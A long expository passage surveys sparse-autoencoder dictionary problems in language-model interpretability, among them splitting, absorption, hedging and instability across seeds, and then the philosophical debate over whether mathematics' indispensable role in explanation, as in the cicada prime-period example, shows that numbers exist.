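A small dictionary has room only for broad latents. When researchers train a larger one on the same activations, several narrower latents often replace a broad one. They call this splitting. Leask and colleagues cite a 2023 example in which a small dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text.

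Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (*A is for Absorption*, 2024) found a similar split in a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, where one latent was active on tokens starting with a capital "L" and another on tokens starting with a small "l". They detected such splits by training a probe on one latent, then on two, and so on. If adding the second latent makes the probe much better at recognising the first letter, the two latents probably each cover some of the tokens that start with it.

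Feature splitting can make a single property of the model look like several. Suppose researchers find latents for harmful requests about weapons, fraud and poisoning, but none for harmful requests in general. They can't conclude that the model treats the three subjects separately, because a smaller dictionary might have one latent for all of them.

Larger dictionaries also contain entirely new latents. To find them, Leask and colleagues added latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, which they call stitching. An added latent that improves the smaller dictionary's reconstruction of activations carries information that was missing, while one that worsens it duplicates information already there. The similarity between latents' directions predicted the outcome fairly well, so the researchers used it to classify the remaining latents.

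In one comparison on GPT-2 Small, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the larger dictionary had no close match in a dictionary half the size. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure". On texts containing that phrase, the smaller dictionary's average error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger dictionary's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. The smaller dictionary was therefore incomplete, and broader categories did not account for all of its errors.

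### Absorption

Split latents are usually easy to recognise. Absorption is harder to notice, because a general latent is active in most of the expected cases but not in a few, where a more specific latent is active instead. In another Gemma-2-2B dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that was active on most tokens starting with "S" but not on "short", where a latent for that word was active.

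The cause is the penalty that training places on active latents. Suppose the activation for "short" is p + c, where p is the direction for starting with "S" and c is the direction for the word itself. A dictionary can reproduce this sum with two active latents, one for each direction. But it can also give the "short" latent the direction p + c and leave the general latent inactive. The reconstruction is just as accurate with one latent fewer, so training favours it. The general latent is then active when

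the word starts with "S" and is not "short".

The researchers confirmed this mechanism in a simulation with four known features. The dictionary recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only together with another, the latent for the more specific feature also absorbed the direction of the general one.

They also checked whether the exception for "short" was in the model or only in the dictionary. The "short" latent's direction was only about a fifth as similar to a probe for the initial "S" as the general latent's was. But the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Removing it strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter of "short", but had no significant effect once the researchers had taken the "starts with S" component out of its direction. The model therefore still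 represented "short" as starting with "S", and the exception was only in the dictionary.

Every language-model dictionary they tested showed some absorption, including hundreds that other researchers had published. How much depends on the dictionary. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained dictionaries of many sizes on two embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers for tasks such as search. For one of these models, they measured how often the best latent for an initial "a" was active on inputs with different second letters:

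| Latents in the dictionary | "ab" | "ap" | "as" | "ah" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96.2% | 87.7% | 99.3% | 100% |
| 2,048 | 23.6% | 33.9% | 38.8% | 100% |
| 131,072 | 95.0% | 93.2% | 98.0% | 100% |

The middle dictionary had separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", and each one's direction included part of the direction for "a". The largest dictionary had these specific latents and a working general latent for "a". When the researchers allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest, the gap in the middle disappeared. This supports the explanation based on the penalty and suggests a remedy. Chanin and colleagues had doubted that changing the dictionary's size or the number of active latents would be enough, but they studied models that generate text, where the remedy may not work as well.

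Absorption is the most direct cause of unexplained exceptions. A general "harmful request" latent might be inactive on requests to make a bomb because a more specific "bomb request" latent activates instead. An alarm based on the general latent would then miss these obviously harmful requests, even though the model still represented them as harmful.

### Hedging

Using a smaller dictionary to avoid absorption creates a different problem, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call hedging. Their paper, *Feature Hedging*, shows that when a dictionary has too few latents, training merges correlated features into one latent.

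In one simple case, a dictionary has a single latent for two features, and the second feature occurs only with the first. Suppose the activation is (1, 0) on 30% of inputs, (1, 1) on 10% and (0, 0) on the rest. A latent with the direction (1, 0) represents the first feature perfectly but misses the second on the 10% of inputs where it occurs, so its average squared error is 0.1. With the direction (0.96, 0.29), the average error is 0.07. Training therefore produces a latent that mixes the two features, although a latent for the first feature alone would be easier to interpret.

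If the features tend to occur apart, the latent instead acquires a negative component of the second feature. A stronger penalty on active latents can prevent the mixing when two features are only weakly correlated, but it doesn't help when they tend to occur apart or when one never occurs without the other.

To measure hedging in real models, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continued training. If an old latent had included part of a feature that now has its own latent, the old latent's direction should shift along the new one's. They measured these shifts and subtracted the amount expected from random directions. In dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B with 128 to 65,536 latents, the remaining shifts were much larger at 4,096 latents and below, but they were above zero in every dictionary.

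Of the three effects, hedging comes closest to producing a disjunctive feature. Peng and colleagues describe what looks like an example: one latent in a 4,096-latent dictionary responds to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films. Their largest dictionary has separate latents for these. The label "transform" fits all three, but they have little in common besides related words. A small dictionary might similarly merge weapons and fraud into one latent because texts about crime often mention both, even if the model never combines them.

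A newer design, the matryoshka sparse autoencoder, trains nested dictionaries, each of which must reconstruct the activations using only its own latents. This encourages general latents and reduces absorption, but Chanin and colleagues found that it also increases hedging because the innermost dictionaries are very small. Adjusting the weight of each level in training improved the balance between the two problems but didn't eliminate either.

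### Agreement across random seeds

Even dictionaries of the same size can differ. Training starts from random weights, which researchers control with a number called a seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed, keeping the model, the data and the data order fixed. They then matched the latents in one dictionary one-to-one with those in the other to maximize their average similarity. They counted a pair as shared if the weights that detect the feature and the direction it adds to the reconstruction each had a similarity of at least 0.7.

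Two dictionaries of about 32,000 latents for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents, and two with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the latents in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Overlap was lower for larger dictionaries, increased with longer training, and depended on the type of autoencoder. Earlier work on GPT-2 found that over 90% of latents were shared, but it used smaller dictionaries and an older autoencoder design.

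Latents that many dictionaries shared were usually easier to label, and all nine dictionaries shared the most frequently active latents. But some latents with accurate labels did not reappear in a second dictionary. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.865 out of 1, compared with an average of 0.72, but its similarity to its counterpart in the other dictionary was only 0.10.

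In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) examined what such unstable latents contribute. The stable latents carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare patterns in the wording. But a group of them could still reflect a part of activation space that reappeared in other dictionaries.

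For example, suppose one dictionary contains the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another contains (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but no direction in one has a similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so by the usual threshold the dictionaries have no latents in common. The space would be a reproducible finding about the model, while the three latents in either dictionary would be only one way of dividing it.

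### Rival circuits for one behaviour

Other methods can also give several answers. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether only one explanation of a behaviour meets the usual standards of interpretability. They used networks so small that they could check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

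In one approach, researchers looked for circuits that gave the same outputs as the whole network and then tried to interpret each neuron as a logical step. Many circuits reproduced the outputs perfectly, and a single circuit could have several consistent interpretations. In the other approach, they started with an algorithm and searched for neurons that matched its variables under interchange interventions. They tried only two algorithms on this network, and each matched perfectly in more than one place.

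Exclusive or is a useful example because we can describe it as either a list or a single property:

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

A and B differ.

The two descriptions agree on every input, but the first combines two separate cases. If a network passes the tests for several algorithms, we can't tell from the tests whether it detects the two cases separately or compares the inputs directly. Sutter and colleagues had obtained trivial matches by allowing very flexible translations between network and algorithm. Here the translations only labeled each activation as 0 or 1, so flexibility can't be the whole problem.

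These networks are tiny, so the results do not show how many rival explanations exist for refusal in a large language model. Méloux and colleagues also question whether an explanation has to be unique. Scientists often accept several explanations that answer different questions or describe a system in different detail. The rival circuits are harder to accept together because they answer the same question at the same level of detail. Researchers could accept any explanation that lets them predict and control the behaviour well enough, or they could adopt stricter criteria or require several kinds of evidence.

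### Coloured shapes

Some of the disagreement between dictionaries comes from how researchers measure simplicity. Leask and colleagues describe two dictionaries for a hypothetical network that represents an object's colour (red, green or blue) and shape (circle, square or triangle) separately. One has six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and a blue square activates two of them. The other has nine, one for each combination, and a blue square activates only one. Since training penalises active latents, a dictionary with enough latents will tend to learn the nine combinations.

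The nine-latent dictionary has no latent for blue, so we have to describe a blue object as one that activates the "blue circle", "blue square" or "blue triangle" latent. The network in this example has a direction for blue, so the disjunction comes entirely from the dictionary.

The difference grows quickly with the number of attributes. If there are n attributes with k possible values each, a dictionary needs kⁿ latents to cover every combination but only n × k to cover every value:

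| Attributes (n) | Values of each (k) | Latents for combinations | Latents for single values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 27 | 9 |
| 5 | 10 | 100,000 | 50 |

The combinations are more economical if we count active latents, since each object needs one instead of n. A different measure, from information theory, is the total number of bits needed to state the dictionary and then describe every object with it. If all nine combinations are equally common, naming one takes log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits. Naming a colour and then a shape takes log₂ 3 + log₂ 3 bits, which is the same. The number of bits per object is also equal in general, because log₂(kⁿ) = n × log₂ k. The dictionary of single values therefore needs fewer bits in total, because it has fewer directions to state.

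This calculation assumes that the code includes the rule that every object has exactly one colour and one shape. Without the rule, the code would have to identify one of the 15 possible pairs of the six latents, which takes log₂ 15 ≈ 3.91 bits per object. With enough objects, the extra bits would outnumber those saved by the smaller dictionary. Which dictionary gives the shorter total description can therefore depend on what we take as known.

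The six-latent dictionary has another advantage that doesn't depend on how we count bits. It can describe a green triangle using its latents for "green" and "triangle" even if no green triangle appeared in training, while a dictionary of combinations may have no latent for one.

Leask and colleagues tested whether real dictionaries contain such combinations by training a second autoencoder, called a meta-SAE, on the directions of 49,152 latents for GPT-2 Small. The meta-SAE expressed each direction as a sum of about four elements from a dictionary of 2,304. For example, a latent for Albert Einstein broke down into elements for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital "E". Given only the labels of a latent's elements, GPT-4o-mini picked the latent's label from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

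Many latents in the large dictionary therefore seem to be combinations. But the meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation among their directions, so these elements may not fully describe the "Einstein" latent. Some elements are also puzzling, such as the one for Californian cities in the latent for the Android operating system. The researchers conclude that no single dictionary size is right for every purpose. They studied only two language models and did not include the largest dictionaries.

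### The atomic theory

Peng and colleagues are more optimistic, proposing that a model has one set of basic features, which they call atoms, and that different dictionaries recover different parts of it. They assume that every activation is exactly a sum of atomic directions, each with a strength of zero or more. The dictionary size M is the total number of atoms, and the description length K is the largest number of atoms needed for any one input. "Description length" here counts active features rather than total bits.

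Under certain conditions, they prove that any dictionary with fewer than M features that reproduces every activation exactly must use at least 2K features on some input. For example, if the atomic dictionary has 1,000 features and needs at most 20 at a time, an exact dictionary with 999 features must sometimes use 40 or more. They also prove that no exact dictionary of any size has a description length below K.

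The doubling is easiest to understand when K is 1. Each input then involves a single atom, and a rival feature used alone can reproduce only one atom. If there are fewer rival features than atoms, at least one atom requires two features, which is 2K. For larger values of K, the proof links each atom to the rival features needed to build it. If the rival dictionary used fewer than 2K features for every input, we could pair each atom with a different rival feature, so the rival would need at least M features after all.

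The theorem that nothing can have a shorter description length does not cover the coloured shapes, which the nine-latent dictionary describes with one feature per object instead of two. It requires rich inputs, meaning that any K atoms can occur together and that their strengths vary independently. In the example, no object is both red and blue, and each colour or shape is either fully present or absent.

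Suppose instead that the strengths of colour and shape could vary. One blue square might have the strengths (0.3, 0.9) and another (0.9, 0.3). These activations point in different directions, so the dictionary of combinations can't reproduce both with a single "blue square" latent. It is unclear how far real text meets the condition, because some properties exclude one another. For instance, a word can't start with both "a" and "b".

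The theorem also requires the directions to be distinct enough that the active atoms can be identified from an activation. A second result drops the assumption that the dictionary is exact and complete, and covers dictionaries that are too small but reconstruct activations nearly as well as their size allows. If any two atoms sometimes occur apart and the number of active latents is suitable, such a dictionary recovers the most common atoms, and larger dictionaries recover more. A further version covers hierarchies, in which a specific feature never occurs without a general one, and predicts that large dictionaries will have latents for both.

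The researchers tested these predictions on their two embedding models, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. The shared fraction was at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which data vary most. The two largest dictionary sizes were best at recovering general and specific features in hierarchies of initial letters, places and species.

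These results are evidence against the view that larger dictionaries only split features into smaller pieces. They conflict less with the low agreement across seeds than they may seem to. Seventy percent of 4,096 latents is about 2,900, or roughly 2% of the largest dictionary, and both studies found that common latents are the most likely to reappear. Paulo and Belrose measured the low agreement in large dictionaries, which contain many rare latents.

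The tests are less demanding than they might seem from the theorems. The theory guarantees that only a small fraction of atoms will be recovered, so a figure well below 70% would also have been consistent with it. Most of the comparisons are between dictionaries, since nobody has an independent list of a model's atoms. Peng and colleagues suggest testing other kinds of representation next, such as language model activations.

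### Economy and unity

Whether a short description indicates that a feature's cases belong together depends on what makes it short. Using fewer active latents causes absorption, where a latent for a general property fails to fire on some cases that have it. A smaller dictionary causes hedging, where one latent mixes properties that merely occur together. Both effects make the dictionary a worse guide to what a feature's cases share.

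Even a dictionary of genuine atoms could contain a disjunctive feature, because the atomic theory restricts how features combine but hardly restricts what activates each one. If a network added one direction to its activations whenever a request was about weapons, fraud or poisoning, that direction would be an atom. Researchers might recover it with every seed and at every large dictionary size. It would still count as one latent, so the problem of spurious unification would remain.

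Using fewer latents is better evidence of unity when the smaller dictionary also describes combinations it wasn't trained on. Suppose requests about eight subjects can be either harmful or harmless. A dictionary needs 16 latents to represent each combination separately, but only 10 to represent the eight subjects, "harmful" and "harmless". Researchers could train the smaller dictionary on text that includes harmless requests about stalking but no harmful ones. If the "harmful" and "stalking" latents were then both active on a request for help stalking someone, the dictionary could use fewer latents because harmful requests about different subjects share something in the model.

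## Does being indispensable to an explanation show that something is real?

A general description is often shorter and easier to use than a list of the cases it covers, but that does not show that it describes something real. Philosophers of mathematics have argued at length about this, mainly using the example of numbers. Scientists use numbers constantly, yet numbers have no location and do not seem to cause anything. Platonists hold that numbers and other mathematical objects exist, while nominalists deny it.

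### Can science do without numbers?

In the 1960s and 1970s, the American philosophers W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam developed what people now call the indispensability argument:

1. We ought to believe in whatever is indispensable to our best scientific theories.
2. Mathematical objects are indispensable to our best scientific theories.
3. So we ought to believe in mathematical objects.

Quine supported premise 1 with holism, the view that observations test a theory as a whole. If astronomers predict an eclipse correctly, their success counts in favour of everything they used to predict it, including mathematics as well as gravity. Penelope Maddy objected that scientists do not treat everything in a successful theory alike. For instance, they calculate with frictionless slopes and continuous fluids, but Baker (2009) points out in *Mathematical Explanation in Science* that we are not tempted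 to believe in these things.

Hartry Field attacked premise 2 in *Science Without Numbers* (1980). Some statements are easy to rewrite without numbers. "There are exactly two Fs" becomes

∃x∃y(Fx ∧ Fy ∧ x ≠ y ∧ ∀z(Fz → (z = x ∨ z = y)))

In words, something is F, something else is F, and nothing besides these is F. Physics is harder to rewrite because it uses numbers to measure quantities such as distance and mass. Field borrowed a method from geometry that describes space using only relations among points, such as one point lying between two others. For example, instead of saying that the distance from a to b is twice the distance from c to d, we can say that some point m lies between a and b and is as far from each of them as c is from d. Field restated Newton's theory of gravity in this way, using points of space-time in place of numbers.

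Field also had to explain why physicists can safely use mathematics if it isn't true. He argued that mathematics is conservative, meaning that any conclusion about physical things that follows from a number-free theory plus mathematics already follows from the number-free theory alone. If a bowl contains exactly two apples, exactly three pears and nothing else, logic by itself implies that it contains exactly five things. The sum 2 + 3 = 5 only lets us reach that conclusion faster. Critics replied that Field's theory needs infinitely many space-time points, which are hardly less mysterious than numbers, and they doubted his method would work for quantum mechanics.

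Joseph Melia argued in a 2000 paper that a nominalist could accept premise 2 and still reject the conclusion. People often say something and then take part of it back. Similarly, a physicist could state a theory that mentions numbers, add that there are no numbers, and mean only what the theory implies about physical things. On this view, numbers merely index physical facts. When a car travels 360 miles at 60 miles an hour, the length of the road and the speed of the car explain why the journey takes six hours. The distance and speed would have different numbers in kilometres, but the explanation would be the same.

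Mark Colyvan, a platonist, replied in 2002 that mathematics also helps to explain things, because it brings different problems under one approach. By then, he and Melia both assumed that general programmes like Field's fail. They also agreed that being indispensable isn't enough and that mathematics has to be indispensable because it helps to explain things, but they disagreed about whether it ever does.

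### The explanatory argument and the cicadas

Baker turned this shared requirement into a new argument:

1. We ought to believe in anything that has an indispensable explanatory role in our best scientific theories.
2. Mathematical objects have such a role.
3. So we ought to believe in mathematical objects.

This version relies on inference to the best explanation, the kind of reasoning that leads physicists to believe in electrons, and doesn't need holism. Platonists had to start from a physical fact whose best explanation depends on mathematics, because a nominalist can reject a mathematical claim such as "there is a prime number between 5 and 10".

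Baker proposed an example in 2005 that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explanation in Mathematics* uses to introduce the subject. Periodical cicadas are North American insects that live underground as larvae for 13 or 17 years, depending on the kind, then emerge for one season to breed and die. Biologists wondered why both periods are prime numbers.

Suppose that a predator also appears in regular cycles. If a cicada with a period of m years and a predator with a period of n years appear together once, they will next do so after

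lcm(m, n) = m × n / gcd(m, n)

years, where lcm is the least common multiple and gcd is the greatest common divisor. A 12-year cicada meets a 4-year predator every 12 years, which is every time it emerges, whereas a 13-year cicada meets it only every 52 years. A 16-year cicada meets a 6-year predator every 48 years, and a 17-year cicada meets it every 102. The table gives the number of years between meetings:

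| Cicada's period | 2-year predator | 3-year predator | 4-year predator | 6-year predator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 13 | 26 | 39 | 52 | 78 |
| 14 | 14 | 42 | 28 | 42 |
| 15 | 30 | 15 | 60 | 30 |
| 16 | 16 | 48 | 16 | 48 |
| 17 | 34 | 51 | 68 | 102 |
| 18 | 18 | 18 | 36 | 18 |

A period doesn't have to be prime to avoid one particular predator. The 15-year cicada meets the 4-year predator less often than the 13-year cicada does, but it meets the 3-year predator every time it emerges. A prime period shares no factor except 1 with any shorter period, so it works well against predators with any shorter period.

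Baker's explanation combines this theorem with biology. Natural selection favours periods that seldom coincide with those of predators, and prime periods coincide with shorter ones least often, so cicadas are likely to evolve prime periods. If conditions limit the period to between 14 and 18 years, it is likely to be 17. Avoiding other kinds of cicada would also favour prime periods, since cross-breeding would produce offspring that emerge at different times from both parents' kinds.

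*The Metarepresentational Role of Mathematics in Scientific Explanations* (McCullough-Benner, 2022) describes a 2001 model by Goles, Schulz and Markus in which the predators also adapt. A 5-year predator facing a 12-year cicada would gain by changing to a period of 4 or 6 years, and the cicada could then escape by changing to 13. After that, neither could gain by changing, because no shorter period shares a factor with 13.

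The biology is uncertain, however. Nobody has direct evidence that the cicadas' ancestors faced predators with regular cycles, though Baker has replied that fossils would not show such cycles. Wakil and Justus argued in 2017 that there is good reason to doubt that the advantage of prime periods played any part in the cicadas' evolution. Many other cicadas have periods that aren't prime. Periodical cicadas also sometimes emerge early or late, most often by four years, which is the difference between 13 and 17. The long periods may therefore have come from delays in development.

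McCullough-Benner responds by asking why the periods are advantageous instead of why cicadas evolved them. This makes the explanation easier to defend, but the periods are advantageous only if there are cyclical predators or rivals to avoid. A platonist who relies on the example needs the biology to be right, because a mistaken explanation gives us no reason to believe in the things it mentions.

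### Whether cicadas need prime numbers

Some nominalists accept the biology but deny that the explanation needs prime numbers. One objection is that whether the periods are prime depends on the unit of time. In months, they are 156 and 204, neither of which is prime. Baker replies that years are not an arbitrary unit, because the seasons affect when insects can emerge. He adds that any other unit would also bring numbers into the explanation, which is all a platonist needs.

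Juha Saatsi suggested using sticks instead of the theorem. We could lay sticks 13 units long end to end beside a row of sticks of another length, and see how far we have to go before the two rows are equally long. Repeating this for other lengths would show that 13 and 17 need the longest rows compared with nearby lengths. This would explain each period by facts about lengths, without mentioning that 13 and 17 are prime.

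Baker thinks this is a worse explanation because it leaves something out. He borrows an account of coincidence from David Owens. Suppose two particles collide, and we can explain why each was at that place at that time, but the two explanations are unrelated. We have then explained where each particle was but not why they were in the same place, and the collision was a coincidence. Likewise, separate demonstrations for 13 and 17 would leave it a coincidence that both periods are prime. We also couldn't use either demonstration to predict the period of a cicada limited to some other range.

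Whether this reply works depends on what needs explaining. Saatsi holds that biologists only have to explain why one period is 13 years and the other 17. Baker answers that biologists were puzzled because both were prime. Sorin Bangu objects that if "prime" is already in the statement to be explained, the argument assumes that there are numbers, and a nominalist need not accept that there is anything to explain. Baker replies that we can restate the fact without referring to numbers. For example, we might say that either period can be cut into equal spans of whole years only by cutting it into single years. If that restatement works, a nominalist can agree that the two periods have something in common and still ask whether numbers help to explain it.

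### Scope and topic generality

Baker (2017), in *Mathematics And Explanatory Generality*, distinguishes two kinds of generality that mathematics can give an explanation. Scope generality is how many other values of the explaining factor the explanation covers for the same subject. The theorem about primes has high scope generality because we can also use it to work out which life cycles would be best if cicadas were limited to periods of 20 to 24 years, or to any other range. Topic generality is how many different subjects an explanation covers.

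His example of topic generality compares cicadas with bicycles. On a fixed-gear bicycle, the back wheel turns whenever the pedals do. A rider without brakes stops by locking the pedals in a certain position and skidding, which wears down the patch of tyre touching the road. Suppose the rear cog has 14 teeth and the rider always locks the pedals in the same position. The number of patches that share the wear is the number of pedal turns it takes for the wheel to return to where it started:

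| Teeth on the front cog | Greatest common divisor with 14 | Patches that share the wear |
|---|---|---|
| 47 | 1 | 14 |
| 48 | 2 | 7 |
| 49 | 7 | 2 |

A front cog with 47 teeth therefore makes the tyre last longest. The number of teeth doesn't have to be prime, because 45 also has no factor in common with 14 and would do just as well.

The cicada and bicycle explanations share part of their mathematics. Two cycles of m and n units coincide gcd(m, n) times in every m × n units. For instance, cycles of 12 and 4 years coincide four times in 48 years, while cycles of 13 and 4 years coincide once in 52. Cycles therefore coincide least often when their lengths have no common factor greater than 1. This is enough to explain the wear on the tyre. The cicada explanation also needs the fact that a prime number shares no such factor with any smaller number.

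An explanation that cites only facts about time, or only facts about lengths of stick, could not cover both subjects. Baker concludes that the mathematics picks out structural facts that go beyond any specific physical facts. He takes this as evidence against the view that the physical facts explain and mathematics only represents them.

### Knowles and Saatsi's reply

Knowles and Saatsi (2019), in *Mathematics and Explanatory Generality*, accept that the mathematical explanations are better than any number-free alternative but deny that this is a reason to believe in numbers. They rely on the what-if account of explanation that Hitchcock and Woodward defend.

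Their main example is a philosopher who keeps failing to divide twenty-three ideas evenly among the three sections of a paper. She fails because no whole number equals 23/3. This explanation has great scope generality, since it also implies that she would have succeeded with twenty-four ideas and that someone with 304 would fail for the same reason. An explanation that covered only twenty-two to twenty-four ideas would miss most of this pattern.

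Knowles and Saatsi then argue that more scope improves an explanation only up to a point. Arithmetic also implies that the philosopher would fail if she had 3 × 10⁸² + 1 ideas, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. But nobody needs to know this to understand why she failed with twenty-three, and it may not even be physically possible to have so many ideas. Similarly, the theorem about primes covers cicadas with periods longer than the age of the universe, which biologists have no reason to care about. The useful questions are those that would be taken seriously in a well-supported science. Knowles and Saatsi do not say exactly where the limit on these questions lies, but they think it is enough that there is one.

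If so, a list can cover all of them without mentioning numbers:

If there is exactly one idea, she can't divide the ideas evenly; if there are exactly two, she can't; if there are exactly three, she can; …

We can rewrite each "exactly" in logic, as with "exactly two Fs" above. Knowles and Saatsi imagine continuing the list to 3 × 10⁸⁴ ideas, far beyond any useful question. A similar list for cicadas could begin with periods of 12 to 18 years, among which 13 and 17 coincide least with all periods shorter than 12. It could then cover other ranges, which would avoid Baker's complaint that the sticks give us no information about them.

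The list is still a much worse explanation, because nobody could use it. The logical formula for "exactly k ideas" needs a clause for each pair of ideas, saying that the two differ, which makes k(k − 1)/2 clauses. For twenty-three ideas that is 253 clauses, and a list covering every number from one to twenty-three would need 2,024. With arithmetic, we divide by three and look for a remainder. Knowles and Saatsi call this advantage cognitive salience, which is how easily people can follow an explanation, see what it implies and notice where it might fail.

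They count ease of grasp as a genuine explanatory virtue because we explain things in order to understand them, and on their account we understand something when we can answer what-if questions about it. Mathematics may therefore be indispensable to the best explanation, but it improves the explanation by presenting facts about ideas and sections more clearly, not by adding facts. They take it as obvious that only further information about what the outcome depends on could give us a reason to believe in new objects. On this view, premise 1 of the explanatory argument fails if "indispensable" includes indispensability to people with limited memory and patience.

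Knowles and Saatsi conclude that topic generality, or covering more topics, improves an explanation only if it helps to answer more questions about the original topic. The arithmetic that explains the philosopher's failure also explains why a mother can't share twenty-three strawberries equally among her three children. But knowing about the strawberries doesn't help us understand why the philosopher failed, because we could already answer every relevant question about her. Similarly, biologists wouldn't understand cicadas better by thinking about bicycles.

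They limit these conclusions to examples for which somebody has offered a number-free alternative. Physicists often explain how a system behaves by describing the space of its possible states, and such explanations may have no number-free version. Continuous quantities are also hard to handle with lists, since even a small range contains infinitely many values. A nominalist would need something more like Field's method for these.

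### Why the entries of a list hang together

One objection is that the list shows case by case that the philosopher can succeed with three, six or nine ideas, but doesn't explain the pattern. Number theory also seems to give a deeper explanation in the cicada example, because it shows that 13- and 17-year life cycles do well for the same reason.

Knowles and Saatsi answer that the entries all describe the same relation in different circumstances, namely that whether she can divide the ideas evenly depends on how many there are. The entries are therefore not separate facts that need to be unified. A platonist may say the pattern holds because of a mathematical fact, but a nominalist can say it holds because this is how the relation works. Knowles and Saatsi regard the feeling that mathematics goes deeper as an intuition, and ask platonists to support it with a theory of explanation as well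 established as theirs.

This is the weakest part of their reply. The entries may all describe one relation, but the list doesn't include that information. From a list of right answers that ended at a million, we could not learn what to expect at a million and one, or whether the same thing prevents division in each case. Someone who says that the relation simply works this way has restated the pattern without explaining it.

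However, a nominalist can explain the pattern without numbers or a list. Suppose the philosopher gives one idea to each section, then another to each, until she has too few left for a full round. She can divide her ideas evenly exactly when none are left over. With twenty-three ideas, two are left after seven rounds. We use numbers to describe this case, but the explanation does not need them, and it applies however many ideas she has. It explains why the entries belong together, and it is as easy to understand as the arithmetic.

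We can do something similar for the cicadas by improving on Saatsi's sticks. A 12-year period and a 4-year period coincide often because we can build both from 4-year blocks. We can't build a 13-year period from equal blocks of whole years longer than one year, so it shares no such block with any shorter period. Ancient Greek mathematicians thought of primes in much this way. Euclid defined a prime as a number that only the unit measures.

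A platonist might reply that such explanations still contain mathematics implicitly. To say that we repeat a step "until there are not enough left", or lay blocks end to end "some number of times", we need the idea of finitely many repetitions, which the logic used for the list cannot express. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants a fully general, number-free proof. Even so, the example shows that a list can leave out something that a general explanation includes, and we don't have to conclude that the missing thing is a number.

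### Whether unlimited questions ever matter

Knowles and Saatsi's argument requires that the useful questions have some limit, even if nobody knows what it is. If there is a limit, a long enough list will reach it. A platonist could object that stopping a list anywhere is arbitrary. Knowles and Saatsi agree, but regard this as another convenience of arithmetic, which saves us from deciding where to stop.

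Their position is harder to defend when the explanation concerns what is impossible however long we try. A trefoil knot is a simple knot in a closed loop, and nobody can untie it without cutting the loop. The usual explanation is that no series of moves would untie it. A list of failed attempts would leave open whether one more move might have worked. Knowles and Saatsi could answer that only the attempts people might actually make are relevant to why everyone has failed so far. But most people would want to know why the knot can't be untied at all, and that question covers any number of moves. Some philosophers also question whether this is a mathematical explanation of a physical fact, so the knot is not a decisive case for platonism either.

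McCullough-Benner finds Knowles and Saatsi persuasive about what scientists need, but thinks they don't explain how mathematical explanations come to have unlimited scope and topic generality. On McCullough-Benner's view, we should be able to explain this whether or not these features are virtues.

### Whether unification counts in its own right

Colyvan and Baker both appealed to unification, but on the what-if account, unification improves an explanation only when it helps answer more questions about what is being explained. Knowles and Saatsi treat this as evidence that unification is not an explanatory virtue in these examples. Someone who values unification could instead treat it as evidence that the what-if account is incomplete. Knowles and Saatsi reply that this person would need a rival account with at least as much independent support, and that biologists show no sign of preferring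 explanations that also apply to things outside biology, such as bicycles.

Knowles (2021), in *Unification and mathematical explanation*, gives arguments against unification that do not depend on the what-if account. His example is a rectangular mattress that will sag evenly only if its owner regularly moves it through all four of its positions on the bed. The owner can reach these by leaving it alone, turning it half a circle, flipping it end over end, or flipping it side over side. Doing any of the three movements twice returns the mattress to where it started, so an owner who always uses the same one will use only two positions, and the mattress will sag unevenly. In mathematical terms, the group of movements is non-cyclic, meaning that no single movement generates all the others.

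The same fact explains why a rectangular rug fades unevenly in sunlight if its owner always turns it the same way, though fading dyes and sagging springs have nothing physical in common. Knowles argues that covering both cases doesn't make the explanation of the mattress any better. If sunlight didn't fade rugs, the mathematics would unify fewer things, but it would explain the sagging mattress just as well.

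An explanation can also improve without unifying more. Hexagonal mattresses have the same problem as rectangular ones, which leads us to ask why. Turning a mattress never changes which side is up, and flipping it twice in the same way puts it back where it was. Knowing this helps us better understand why the rectangular mattress sags, although the new explanation covers exactly the same mattresses as the old one. In Knowles's view, comparing the cases helped us find the better explanation but isn't what makes it better.

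He also examines Sam Baron's 2020 account, which holds, roughly, that a mathematical fact explains a physical one if a single pattern of argument uses it in at least two areas with different physical laws, and no purely physical pattern unifies the same cases. The mathematics seems to explain why the mattress sags, but it fails this test because we can say in physical terms that no single movement, however often repeated, takes the mattress through every position.

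Knowles thinks the difficulty is general. People judge whether mathematics explains something by looking at one example, without checking whether the same mathematics works elsewhere. If being explanatory depended on those other cases, it would be unclear how anyone could recognise an explanation. Being able to unify many possible cases is not enough to make mathematics explanatory either. A train that travels 10 kilometres at 10 kilometres an hour takes an hour because 10/10 = 1. The same calculation works for many other journeys and kinds of movement, but most people think it only helps us work out the answer.

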